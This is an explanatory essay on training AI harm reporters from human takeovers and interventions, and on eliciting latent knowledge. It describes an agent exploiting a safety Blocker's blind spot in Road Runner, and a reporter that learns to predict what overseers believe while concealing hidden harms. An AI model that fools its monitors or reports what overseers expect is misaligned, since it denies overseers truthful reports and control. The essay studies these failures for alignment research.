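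Let $p(z)$ be the probability that a plan would cause harm if nobody intervened. Let $r(z)$ be the probability that the person intervenes when harm is coming, and $f(z)$ the probability that they intervene when it isn't. The best possible forecast of an intervention $T$ is then

$$\Pr(T=1\mid z)=r(z)\,p(z)+f(z)\,\big(1-p(z)\big).$$

If $r$ and $f$ were the same in every situation, with $r$ larger than $f$, this forecast would rise with the true risk and rank plans correctly. In practice, both vary. In the warehouse, $r$ is close to zero for goods that break silently inside an intact box, and $f$ may be high for lifts that look rough but do no damage.

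### A driver who notices 35 dangers out of 50

Suppose a company divides its test drives with an automated car into 10,000 short stretches. In 50 of them, the car would hit something if the safety driver left it alone. The driver notices 35 of these dangers and takes over in time. The driver also takes over 65 times for comfort or out of caution, when the car would not have hit anything.

| | Driver took over | Driver did not take over | Total |
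|---|---|---|---|
| Collision without a takeover | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| No collision without a takeover | 65 | 9,885 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the takeovers, 35% prevented a collision (the labels' *precision*), and 70% of dangers led to a takeover (their *recall*). The labels are wrong for 80 stretches, whereas labelling every stretch "no harm" would be wrong for only 50. If the world model predicts all 50 collisions, a direct translator disagrees with the labels 80 times, and training would favour a reporter that predicts the driver's takeovers.

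Reviewers could watch the recordings and discard the 65 unnecessary takeovers, which would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 70%. As with the clerks' misses, if the driver's lapses were random, the best yes-or-no reporter would still flag every danger. But if the driver always misses cyclists behind parked vans, the reporter can learn not to flag them.

The 15 missed dangers end in real collisions, so the accident records contain the very cases that the takeovers leave out.

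### A blocker that imitates its overseer

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an early reporter of this kind on three Atari games. A human watched every frame while a learning agent played a slowed-down game. Before each move, the human could block the agent's proposed action, substitute a safe one and give the agent a penalty. The researchers stored each game state and proposed action with a label for whether the human had blocked the action. After about four and a half hours of human oversight, they trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the human for the rest of the agent's training.

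| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Character dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received penalties but were not blocked never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the Blocker also worked with agents other than the one it had learned from, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

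Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. By that definition the overseer can't be wrong, so predicting the human's judgment and predicting the catastrophe are the same task. Even so, a Blocker trained to predict the human's judgment missed catastrophes in the game Road Runner. The agent learned that dying at a certain moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers presume that the Blocker failed because this position was unusual.

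The researchers then looked through the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes and spent 20 minutes correcting them. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The overseer's decisions had evidently contained errors, which the researchers could find because anyone can see afterwards whether Road Runner died. Nobody can check a decision against the outcome in this way after a takeover on a real road.

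All three catastrophes were also "locally avoidable", meaning that a last-moment correction could prevent them, so the overseer only had to recognise imminent trouble. A worker who watches someone stack jars badly on Monday can't press a button when the jars fall on Thursday, so interventions are a poor source of labels for harm that happens long after its cause.

The cost of the labels rises as the system improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

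$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

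### Failure as a departure from human driving

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, avoided waiting for takeovers by comparing a driving model with people who drove the whole time. The model predicted the steering angle and speed from camera images. Wherever its prediction differed too much from what the human did, the researchers recorded a failure:

$$g_t=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|A_t-\bar A_t|\geq T_a\ \text{ or }\ |S_t-\bar S_t|\geq T_s\,\big],$$

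where $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed and the bars mark the model's predictions. The strictest thresholds were 5 degrees and 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. A second network learned to predict whether a failure would occur at any point in the next two seconds.

About 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland were divided equally between training the driving model, training the failure predictor and testing. The predictor needed its own data because a driving model makes fewer mistakes on the recordings it learned from than on new ones.

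To test the predictor, the researchers gave a human control in the scenes it rated most hazardous and compared this with doing so at regular intervals. When the human did 25% of the driving, they report that using the predictor improved safety over the regular schedule by 19% for the strictest thresholds and 154% for the loosest. They suggest that noise in the steering and speed recordings matters more when the thresholds are strict.

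"Safety" here means agreement with the human driver. The driving model often failed at intersections, partly because it didn't know where the driver wanted to go. A car that turns left where the human turned right has made a navigation error, but it may have driven safely. This definition would also count a model as safe if it copied a human's habit of following other cars too closely.

Hecker and colleagues also raise a problem for labels from real takeovers. A driver who supervises an automated car has to pay constant attention, which is hard because rarely having to act is boring. The problem gets worse as the automation improves. They argue this without having measured drivers' attention.

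Suppose the bored driver in the invented example now notices only 20 of the 50 dangers. Collisions double from 15 to 30, while takeovers fall from 100 to 85, which looks like progress. The effect on the reporter may be worse. Even if the driver's lapses are random, most dangers now carry the label "no takeover", so a yes-or-no reporter that minimises its errors would stop flagging any of them.

### Planning around predicted disengagements

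Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, turned intervention labels into something close to the harm reporter of a planning system. A small wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged the automation when the robot hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to do so, then put it back on the sidewalk. The network takes a camera image $o_t$ and the next $H$ steering commands, and predicts a disengagement probability for each step:

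$$f_\theta(o_t,\,a_{t:t+H})\rightarrow \hat d_{t:t+H}.$$

The planner searches for the commands with the lowest total. Because the forecast depends on the planned actions, the robot can compare turning left with turning right in front of the same parked bicycle. Kahn and colleagues point out that the robot doesn't need a description of its task, since the person specifies it implicitly through disengagements.

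The training data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 metres. On 2.3 km of new sidewalks, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A robot that imitated the engaged driving averaged 13.4 metres, and one trained with an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0. In another test, the researchers ran the method on 1.3 km of new sidewalk, added the recordings to the training data and ran it again on the same stretch. The average distance rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres.

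These results are strong for a robot that should do what its supervisor wants, but they are weaker evidence about harm because the training labels and the test score both came from the same kind of human decision. Entering an empty driveway counted as a failure, just as a collision did.

Two details of the training affect how an overseer should read the forecasts. First, no data exist for the steps after a disengagement, because the person was repositioning the robot. Kahn and colleagues filled these steps with random actions and further disengagement labels, which assumes that no action can get the robot out once it is in trouble. This assumption lets the network learn from images taken just before a disengagement, but it is a rule the researchers chose, not something they observed.

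They also made sure that half of each training batch consisted of sequences ending in a disengagement, so that the network saw enough of them. This inflates the probabilities. If a share $\pi$ of the original examples contains a disengagement and training raises that share to one half, a true probability $q$ becomes

$$q'=\frac{q(1-\pi)}{q(1-\pi)+(1-q)\pi}.$$

Suppose all 65 unnecessary takeovers in the invented example happen on 500 harmless approaches to roundabouts. The driver takes over in 13% of these approaches, and takeovers make up 1% of all stretches. Rebalancing raises the forecast for a roundabout to 94%. It would also raise forecasts enough to catch dangers that a bored driver notices only 40% of the time, so operators face a trade-off between missing those dangers and warning about every roundabout. They can convert the probabilities back if they know $\pi$, but a planner that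 uses the unconverted forecasts would take detours to avoid roundabouts.

### Takeovers without a human

Robot learning since then has mostly used interventions to improve the robot's actions rather than to build a separate reporter. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several such methods. In HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take control, and the robot learns from the corrections. ThriftyDAgger makes that decision from measures of novelty and risk. RLIF turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward. This signal is the closest of the three to a harm label, because RLIF can learn from a person who recognises trouble but does not correct it well.

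In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to intervene, which corrective actions to take, and when to return control. A human can still take over as a backstop. This means a person doesn't have to watch constantly, but a reporter trained on the agent's interventions would learn to predict another model's estimate of when help is needed.

Driving researchers have turned to simulated experts because little takeover data is public. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based driver that reads the exact positions of roads and vehicles from the CARLA simulator. It runs alongside the learned driving system and takes over for two seconds if it detects a collision risk or if its steering command differs from the learned system's by more than a threshold. The learned system imitates the expert's corrections, then learns to prefer them to its own choices. The researchers report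 a 12.5% improvement in driving score over the previous best method on their benchmark.

The "takeover" labels here come from two rules. The collision rule uses privileged simulator state, while the steering rule measures departure from an expert, much as Hecker and colleagues did. Neither rule measures when a person would have become worried. The simulated expert never gets bored or takes over for comfort, but it did make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had to discard recordings in which it crashed, left the route or got stuck.

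### What 16,446 real takeovers contain

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the data that earlier researchers lacked. Wang and Zhou collected 20-second clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip combines road video with the vehicle's motion and the driver's inputs. The cars had Level 2 assistance, which controls steering and speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible.

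| What the driver was doing | Clips |
|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar control | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
| Unusual or unclear situation | 254 |
| Keeping the lane or following a car | 6,329 |

About 60% of the takeovers belong to the first three groups. In most of these, the driver probably wanted to do something the system couldn't do, such as turn at a junction. A reporter trained on the raw clips would learn a lot about routes and red lights. Sorting the clips is also hard. When the research team relabelled 325 of them without knowing the first labels, the new labels matched the first ones for 79.4% of the clips.

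After a final review, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers during lane keeping or car following. They then asked what prompted drivers to take over when approaching a car ahead. Their central measure is *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap,

$$\Lambda=\frac{\max(v-v_L,\,0)}{s},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_L$ the speed of the car ahead and $s$ the gap. From 822 recordings of what drivers did after taking over, the researchers fitted a formula for human braking. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, it is

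$$a_H=-3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\Lambda.$$

For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, has a looming of 0.1 per second. The formula gives braking of about 1.5 m/s². If the assistance system doesn't brake, the actual looming soon exceeds what human braking would have produced. Wang and Zhou call the difference "excess looming". They calculated it over one-second intervals in 1,887 episodes, 308 of which ended in a takeover within three seconds.

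Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second, after controlling for speed, closing speed and looming itself. At those odds, a 2% probability would rise to about 2.4%. The association held within individual drives, but adding excess looming improved the forecasts only slightly. With it, they ranked a random interval that ended in a takeover above a random one that did not 76.5% of the time, up from 75.6%.

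The result suggests that takeovers partly record how much a car's braking differs from ordinary human braking. This difference often matters for safety, but it isn't the same as an approaching collision. Wang and Zhou state that their data don't show how a situation would have developed if the assistance had stayed on.

Takeover labels also need careful timing, because in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged, although the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. A reporter that reads pedal or steering signals could score well by detecting that the driver is already intervening. The study's predictors excluded driver inputs, and developers of a harm reporter should do the same or move the label back to the driver's first action.

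Danger can also continue after a takeover. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead at disengagement, 78.5% came closer to a collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before, measured by the time to collision at current speeds. Developers who label all manual driving as safe will mislabel some of the most dangerous seconds in the recording.

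### What counts as a disengagement?

Company records of takeovers are hard to compare because the definition varies. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) defines a disengagement as any event that ends automated driving, and describes California's definition at the time as narrower, covering certain safety-relevant cases. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since written, in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, that the same reporting rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary or routine ones. If the regulator and a leading company read the rule so differently, a reporter trained on several companies' records could learn each company's reporting habits.

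New California rules, approved on 28 April 2026, replace disengagement reports with reports of takeovers that respond to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". Such a failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV made the change because, it says, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had also argued that the old rule made safety problems hard to find among routine events.

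The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles, broader collision reports and data on miles travelled among the other new measures. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others follow in stages. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

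The new reports should have higher precision as harm labels because they exclude takeovers for comfort, but their recall may be lower. If a driver takes over because a fully working system is about to misjudge a cyclist, a company might class the takeover as precautionary and leave it out. The label then depends on the company's diagnosis as well as the driver's belief. Developers who want to train a reporter should keep the full internal record and note the reason for each takeover, regardless of what they must send to the state.

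### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

Simulation offers a way to estimate the outcome that a takeover prevented. Waymo, which operates automated taxis, used it to assess 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. Schwall and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position and motion just before the takeover and runs the driving software that was in use that day.
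2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If the paths overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other road user's recorded behaviour. The model includes a response time and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity of the contact.

The third step matters because other people react to the car. In one of Waymo's examples, the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The operator takes over to keep up speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a replay without the takeover, the automated car slows down and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

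The replay showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. It showed contact in the other 27, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements in total. By this measure, the precision of Waymo's takeovers was below 0.1%, compared with 35% in the invented example. This is weak evidence about the operators' judgment, because the count includes every time automated driving ended, for any reason.

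Together with driverless trips, the study lists 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated ones were real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. The two kinds of record cover different accidents:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |

Training a reporter only on actual outcomes would have provided a single example of a crossing or turning collision. Takeovers prevented the others, including four of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag. An operator can often stop for a car that runs a stop sign but can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a light.

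The replays depend heavily on assumptions about other people. For a car coming the wrong way at night, the analysts assumed its driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted, and the simulation produced an impact at 29 mph. An alert driver might have swerved. In other cases, the model gives one fixed response to each situation, so a replay returns "contact" or "no contact" even if, say, three drivers in ten would have reacted too late. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilistic models as an alternative but chose the fixed response for simplicity and transparency.

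The procedure may also miss contacts, because it models another person's reaction only if the first replay shows an overlap. Suppose an operator brakes sharply, which alarms an oncoming driver, who stops before turning. Without the braking, that driver might have turned across the car's path. In the replay, however, the recorded driver still stops, so there is no overlap and no further check.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also says that correctly understanding how humans would have reacted is critical to deciding whether a collision would have happened. Waymo uses closed-course tests to check its assumptions about the automated car, such as whether simulated braking matches real braking. These tests can't show how a surprised stranger would behave. The behaviour models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

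More recent figures from Wang and Zhou suggest how quickly this uncertainty grows. Over five seconds, their braking formula predicted the gap to the car ahead with a typical error of 1.34 metres when they supplied the other car's real movements, and 1.84 metres when they had to predict those movements too. Those figures are for ordinary car following, and drivers in an emergency may be harder to predict. A replayed label is therefore most reliable for the first seconds after a takeover and for hazards that don't react, such as a kerb or a parked car.

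### When intervention labels are the best available

Takeovers may be the only acceptable source of labels for severe harm on real roads. A company can't let a car run into a pedestrian to check whether the driver was right to brake. Simulated crashes avoid injuries but rely on simulated people. A takeover at least comes from a real situation that the current system got into, and safety drivers produce these labels during testing anyway.

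Interventions and takeovers work best as labels when the danger is easy to see and a late correction can still prevent it, as in Pong or on the sidewalk. They are also the natural choice when the human's wishes define the failure. If residents don't want robots in their driveways, a person who removes the robot has labelled the case correctly, even though the robot would have done no damage.

An overseer who is present can also know more than someone watching a recording. A warehouse worker may hear glass crack inside a closed box and stop the next lift of the same kind. If the latent state reflects what made the goods fragile, the label from that intervention can teach the reporter something the video didn't show.

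## What changes when the world model also models its overseers?

A worker who stands close enough to hear glass crack is probably in view of the robot's camera. A world model that predicts the camera images then has to predict the worker too, including whether he will set a box aside or let it pass. His choice depends on what he has noticed, so the model can predict him better if its latent state represents what he believes.

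*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes this argument about text. What people write depends on their beliefs and desires, so a language model that infers them can better predict the next words. The paper counts part of a model's state as an agent's "belief" if it carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and as a "desire" if it is independent of those observations but carries information about what the agent does. By this definition, a number in the warehouse latent state represents a supervisor's belief about a box if it carries a lot of information about what she has seen of the box, regardless of what is actually inside.

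Suppose the supervisor stands at the end of the belt and sets aside every box that looks damaged. Over the 1,000 lifts, the latent state could then support two forecasts, that 100 lifts will crush goods and that she will set aside only the 80 boxes with visible damage. If people label the recordings by eye, her predicted reaction matches all 1,000 labels, while the predicted condition of the goods matches 980. A reporter can reach zero loss without learning how people judge boxes, because the world model already predicts her reaction. Christiano and colleagues call this *weight-sharing*, since the reporter reuses the weights, or learned parameters, that the world model uses to predict people.

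### Why copying the overseer is cheap

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano (2021) imagines a system that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. The system may predict that someone is going to blackmail Alice. A direct translator would reveal this when asked, but a human simulator would conceal it if the people who supply the labels would not find out.

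Both reporters need the same world model. The human simulator only has to find in it the answer that people will enter into the training set. The direct translator needs rules that connect the model's internal variables with ordinary language. Christiano illustrates the difference with invented sizes of 1,000 bits for the human simulator and 10,000 for the direct translator, in addition to a trillion bits for the world model.

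A *simplicity prior*, a preference for shorter descriptions, halves a reporter's prior probability for each additional bit, so the human simulator starts 9,000 bits ahead. Correct labels on hidden-harm cases can make up the difference, but it takes many of them. If both reporters give their own answers a probability of 99%, each such label favours the direct translator by

$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 6.6\ \text{bits},$$

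so the operators would need about 1,360 correctly labelled hidden crushes. The warehouse records contain 20. Training a neural network doesn't literally count bits, and the sizes are made up, but the calculation shows how a cheap shortcut can outweigh a few good labels.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes the same shortcut for an AI system that has to learn what a strawberry is. One person places objects in front of a camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry on the pedestal. A causal chain runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes and judgment to the hand that presses the button. Yudkowsky argues that concepts closer to the end of this chain fit the labels better, because they include the errors people make along the way. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, the label is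 explained by the peel on the floor and not by anything about strawberries.

The shortcut may appear late, because an AI system might understand strawberries early in its development and the person with the button only much later. In the warehouse, a world model trained on a month of video may predict boxes well but people poorly. After a year of video, it may predict the supervisor well too. If the operators then retrain the reporter on the same labels, it could switch from reporting what happens to the goods to reporting how the supervisor would react.

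### Can a reporter simulate people by itself?

Christiano and colleagues say reuse seems "almost inevitable" if developers train the reporter together with the world model. They gave it little space in their 2021 report because blocking it would not solve the problem. A reporter without access to the world model's people could learn to simulate a human by itself, and doing so could still be simpler than translating. They also prefer to study the version without reuse because it needs fewer assumptions and applies to world models of any subject.

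The definition of a human's answer in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* supports this. An idealised human who observes $\omega$ answers question $q$ with

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big),$$

where $s$ is a possible course of events as the human understands the world, $O(s)$ is what the human would observe in that case, and Answer turns the resulting probabilities into a reply. The formula doesn't require a person in the scene. A reporter can approximate it from the predicted observations and a human's general assumptions about the world.

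Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The world model tracks every cell. The humans in the example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain changes in these counts as objects that drift, flicker or stand still. A direct translator must encode the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A human simulator must encode only the rules the objects seem to follow, and the description of those rules grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be the simpler reporter, even though it uses nothing from the world model's representation of people.

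Yudkowsky expects something similar if developers bar the concept of a strawberry from drawing on the model of the second person. The system might learn to use properties of the strawberry complicated enough to model that person's reactions. The disagreement is therefore mostly one of emphasis. Yudkowsky focuses on faulty labels and the overseer's presence in the AI's model, while Christiano and colleagues stress that human reasoning may be easier to learn than the translation even if every label is correct.

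### What would blocking reuse achieve?

Christiano's invented sizes can also show what operators might gain by blocking reuse. The figures of 8,000 and 12,000 bits in this table are also invented.

| How the reporter gets its knowledge of people | Size of human simulator | Size of direct translator | Correct hidden-harm labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it from the world model | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | About 1,360 |
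| Learns it separately, at moderate cost | 8,000 bits | 10,000 bits | About 300 |
| Learns it separately, at high cost | 12,000 bits | 10,000 bits | None |

Although blocking reuse gives no guarantee, as Christiano and colleagues say, it could be worth doing for a company that can stage 300 hidden crushes but not 1,360.

How much a reporter gains from reusing the world model's model of its overseers depends largely on how complicated their judgment is. A viewer mostly judges whether a box looks dented, and the latent state represents that whether or not anyone stands at the belt. Even a reporter as small as the ContactGuard monitor, whose 385 adjustable parameters were far too few for its own model of human reasoning, could therefore imitate the viewers without using a model of a person. Reuse should matter more for a veteran supervisor who infers damage from the sound of a lift, the weight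 of the box and the kind of goods. A reporter that reads her predicted reaction gets the benefit of all this experience at once, whereas one that doesn't would have to learn her habits from the labels.

Operators could separate the two effects by training one world model on recordings that show the supervisor and another on the same recordings with her cropped out, then training an identical reporter for each model on the viewers' labels. If the reporter for the second model flags more hidden crushes, reuse was part of the problem. If both reporters miss the same 20, they have probably learned the viewers' rule from the boxes.

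Other proposals restrict what the reporter may know about minds, or penalise it for relying on quantities that the world model computes late. Christiano's post instead tries to cancel the advantage of reuse by learning both reporters in two stages:

1. Training determines half of the world model and both reporters, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. With $N$ bits for the whole world model, this costs $N/2+11{,}000$ bits.
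2. Training fills in the rest of the world model and keeps only versions in which the two reporters agree on questions that people answer correctly.

Few of the conceivable ways of modelling people would have them use language correctly, so the required agreement rules out almost all of them. Christiano estimates that this saves the 10,000 bits spent on the direct translator:

$$\Big(\frac{N}{2}+11{,}000\Big)+\Big(\frac{N}{2}-10{,}000\Big)=N+1{,}000.$$

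That is the cost of the world model with the human simulator alone, so the direct translator no longer starts behind.

Christiano adds a second labelling process to make training favour the direct translator. In the first, simple process, a person in the scene answers the questions. In the second, complex process, investigators compare camera footage, several people's accounts and computer records, perhaps with AI's help, and correct some of that person's mistakes. A reporter that copies the person in the scene no longer fits the corrected labels. A reporter that predicts the investigators' answers still fits them, so the plan relies on the investigation being harder to simulate than the person.

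Christiano calls the assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and expects few of the details to hold up. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post written after joint work with him, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them. By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues doubted that having people in the world model could help at all. A human simulator also completely describes how people answer questions, so it would save as many bits as the direct translator.

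### Leaving people out of the world model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on AI systems that don't model people. Their main argument is that audits are less informative when a system models humans. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and its examiners like the result. If the system has no model of human judgment, the design is probably good, because the system had no way to aim for one that only looks good. The examiners' approval is weaker evidence if the system does have such a model. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares with past tests instead of studying the subject, so that a high score reveals less about what the student knows.

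The warehouse operators face this problem if they audit the reporter by watching the video. A human simulator would get a perfect score, so they have to open boxes to audit the reporter independently.

Even if the model contains no people, the process still selects for designs that look good if examiners reject those that look bad and developers adjust the system until nobody objects. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying, because the selection happens only when people audit and repair the system, not throughout its own search for a design. They also worry that a bug could do more damage in a system with an accurate psychological model of people, because such a system is close to one that uses the model to manipulate people.

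They acknowledge that the alternative is difficult. Many useful tasks are hard to specify without reference to human wishes, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. The difficulty is more immediate for a harm reporter, because a plan's potential victims are often people. A world model without people can't predict that a worker will reach under the robot arm for a fallen parcel, and a car's world model would leave out pedestrians.

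Operators can be more selective about what they leave out of the training video. To protect a worker, the model has to predict where he will move and whether he has noticed the arm, but not whether a supervisor will think a box is intact. Masking the inspection table would therefore keep much of the information about supervisors' verdicts out of the model while leaving the workers near the robot in view. The separation would not be perfect, since a model that predicts whether someone has noticed an arm has learned something about what people notice.

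### World models of a supervising driver

Some driving researchers now model the overseer deliberately. Chi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver-WM*, built a world model of the driver of a partly automated car, who has to supervise the system and take over when necessary. The model receives synchronised video of the cabin and the road. A frozen vision-language model turns each view into 2,048 numbers per time step, and the world model predicts how the driver's numbers will change as the traffic develops:

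$$\hat z^{\text{int}}_{t+1}=(1-g_t)\odot\tilde z^{\text{int}}_{t+1}+g_t\odot m_t.$$

Here $\tilde z^{\text{int}}_{t+1}$ is a forecast made from the driver's current state, $m_t$ summarises the traffic context for the driver, and the gate $g_t$ sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly that context affects each number in the forecast. A decoder turns the result into the positions of points on the driver's body.

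The model also learns to recognise the driver's behaviour and emotion, mainly to improve its latent state. These predictions can matter for safety, but a driver who has not noticed a cyclist may have the same posture as one who has. Accurate posture forecasts therefore do not prove that the model represents what the driver believes about the road.

The design offers one way to restrict reuse. It rolls the road state forward without using the driver state, so a harm reporter connected only to the road state couldn't copy the forecast of the driver's reaction. The reporter could still learn from takeover labels which hazards drivers tend to overlook. The one-way connection also makes the road forecast less useful for planning, because it leaves out how traffic responds when the driver brakes.

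*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) models the driver for a different purpose. A small, fast monitor uses cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the driver as under high or low demand. The world model forecasts the probability of high demand, the probability that the monitor will be wrong, and the penalty for each possible response, such as accepting the monitor's output or issuing a warning.

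In tests by Qiu and colleagues, always accepting the fast answer missed 17.37% of high-demand cases. A learned rule that accepted it only when it seemed reliable reduced unsafe misses to about 5%. This result applies to selective monitoring in general, and they treat the world model as an additional source of evidence. They also found that thresholds chosen on validation data could drift for the groups on which the system did worst.

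Neither model is designed to predict a driver's false belief about a hazard. But forecasting the fast monitor's errors is close to predicting when an evaluator will be wrong, which an evaluation simulator has to do. Operators with such a forecast for their own labellers could use it to choose which labels to check, while a reporter with access to it could use it to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

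### Do language models keep facts and beliefs apart?

A reporter can choose between describing the goods and repeating the supervisor's opinion of them only if the latent state represents both. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of the facts and of a person's beliefs about them in language models. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in the other.

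| Statement | True in the story | Noor's belief if she sees the swap | Noor's belief if she misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | True | False |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | False | True |

The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activity of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Classifiers for many heads could predict whether a statement was true. Classifiers for most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether the main character believed the statement, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. For some heads, classifiers could also distinguish the combinations of whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it.

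A belief that can be read from the model's activity might still not affect its answers. To test this, Zhu and colleagues altered the activity. The unaltered model answered 33% of questions about characters' false beliefs correctly. Pushing its activity in the direction that marks statements as "believed by the character but false" raised this to 66%, while pushing it in a random direction left it at 33%. The same push that raised accuracy on false beliefs lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. In the warehouse, a similar direction would mark the hidden crushes, where the supervisor believes that the goods are fine and they aren't.

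*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the truth can still be read from a model that has learned to output something else. The researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob's rule accepts a result whose first digit is one too high. They then trained linear probes on Alice's examples only, where the labels fit both "report the truth" and "report what the model will output". Testing a probe on Bob's examples, where these two rules can give different answers, shows which one it has learned.

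Probes on the middle layers mostly reported the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the gap that a probe recovers,

$$\frac{A-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceil}}-A_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $A$ is the probability that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in his contexts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% when it learned from easy questions and faced hard ones. In the harder test, it recovered only 40% on one set of science questions.

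This is some of the best evidence that training can teach a probe to track the truth when the labels fit two rules, but all the labels from Alice's examples were correct. Probes trained on Bob's labels did not follow the model's output when it answered correctly as Alice, which suggests that they had learned his errors as a rule. Bob is only a name attached to a rule, so the model never had to work out what he could have observed. When Roger and colleagues added to their stories about tampering statements of what an auditor would find, one of their probes apparently learned to predict the auditor's findings.

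### From stories to cameras

The language models in these experiments had at most 12 billion parameters, and the stories about Noor state outright what happened and what she saw. A robot's world model has to infer the state of the goods and the supervisor's belief from images, and it may never learn either. Mootz and colleagues' world model lost a block that was plainly visible in its maze, and a supervisor who appears in the corner of a few frames may have just as little effect on the prediction loss. The model could then represent her as a moving shape without beliefs.

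Zhu and colleagues found that the facts of a story were easier to decode from their language model than the character's belief. The reverse could be true in the warehouse, because the camera records the supervisor's reaction but not the hidden crush. Training therefore favors representing the reaction over the crush, and a latent state might predict the supervisor well while containing almost nothing about the goods inside the box.

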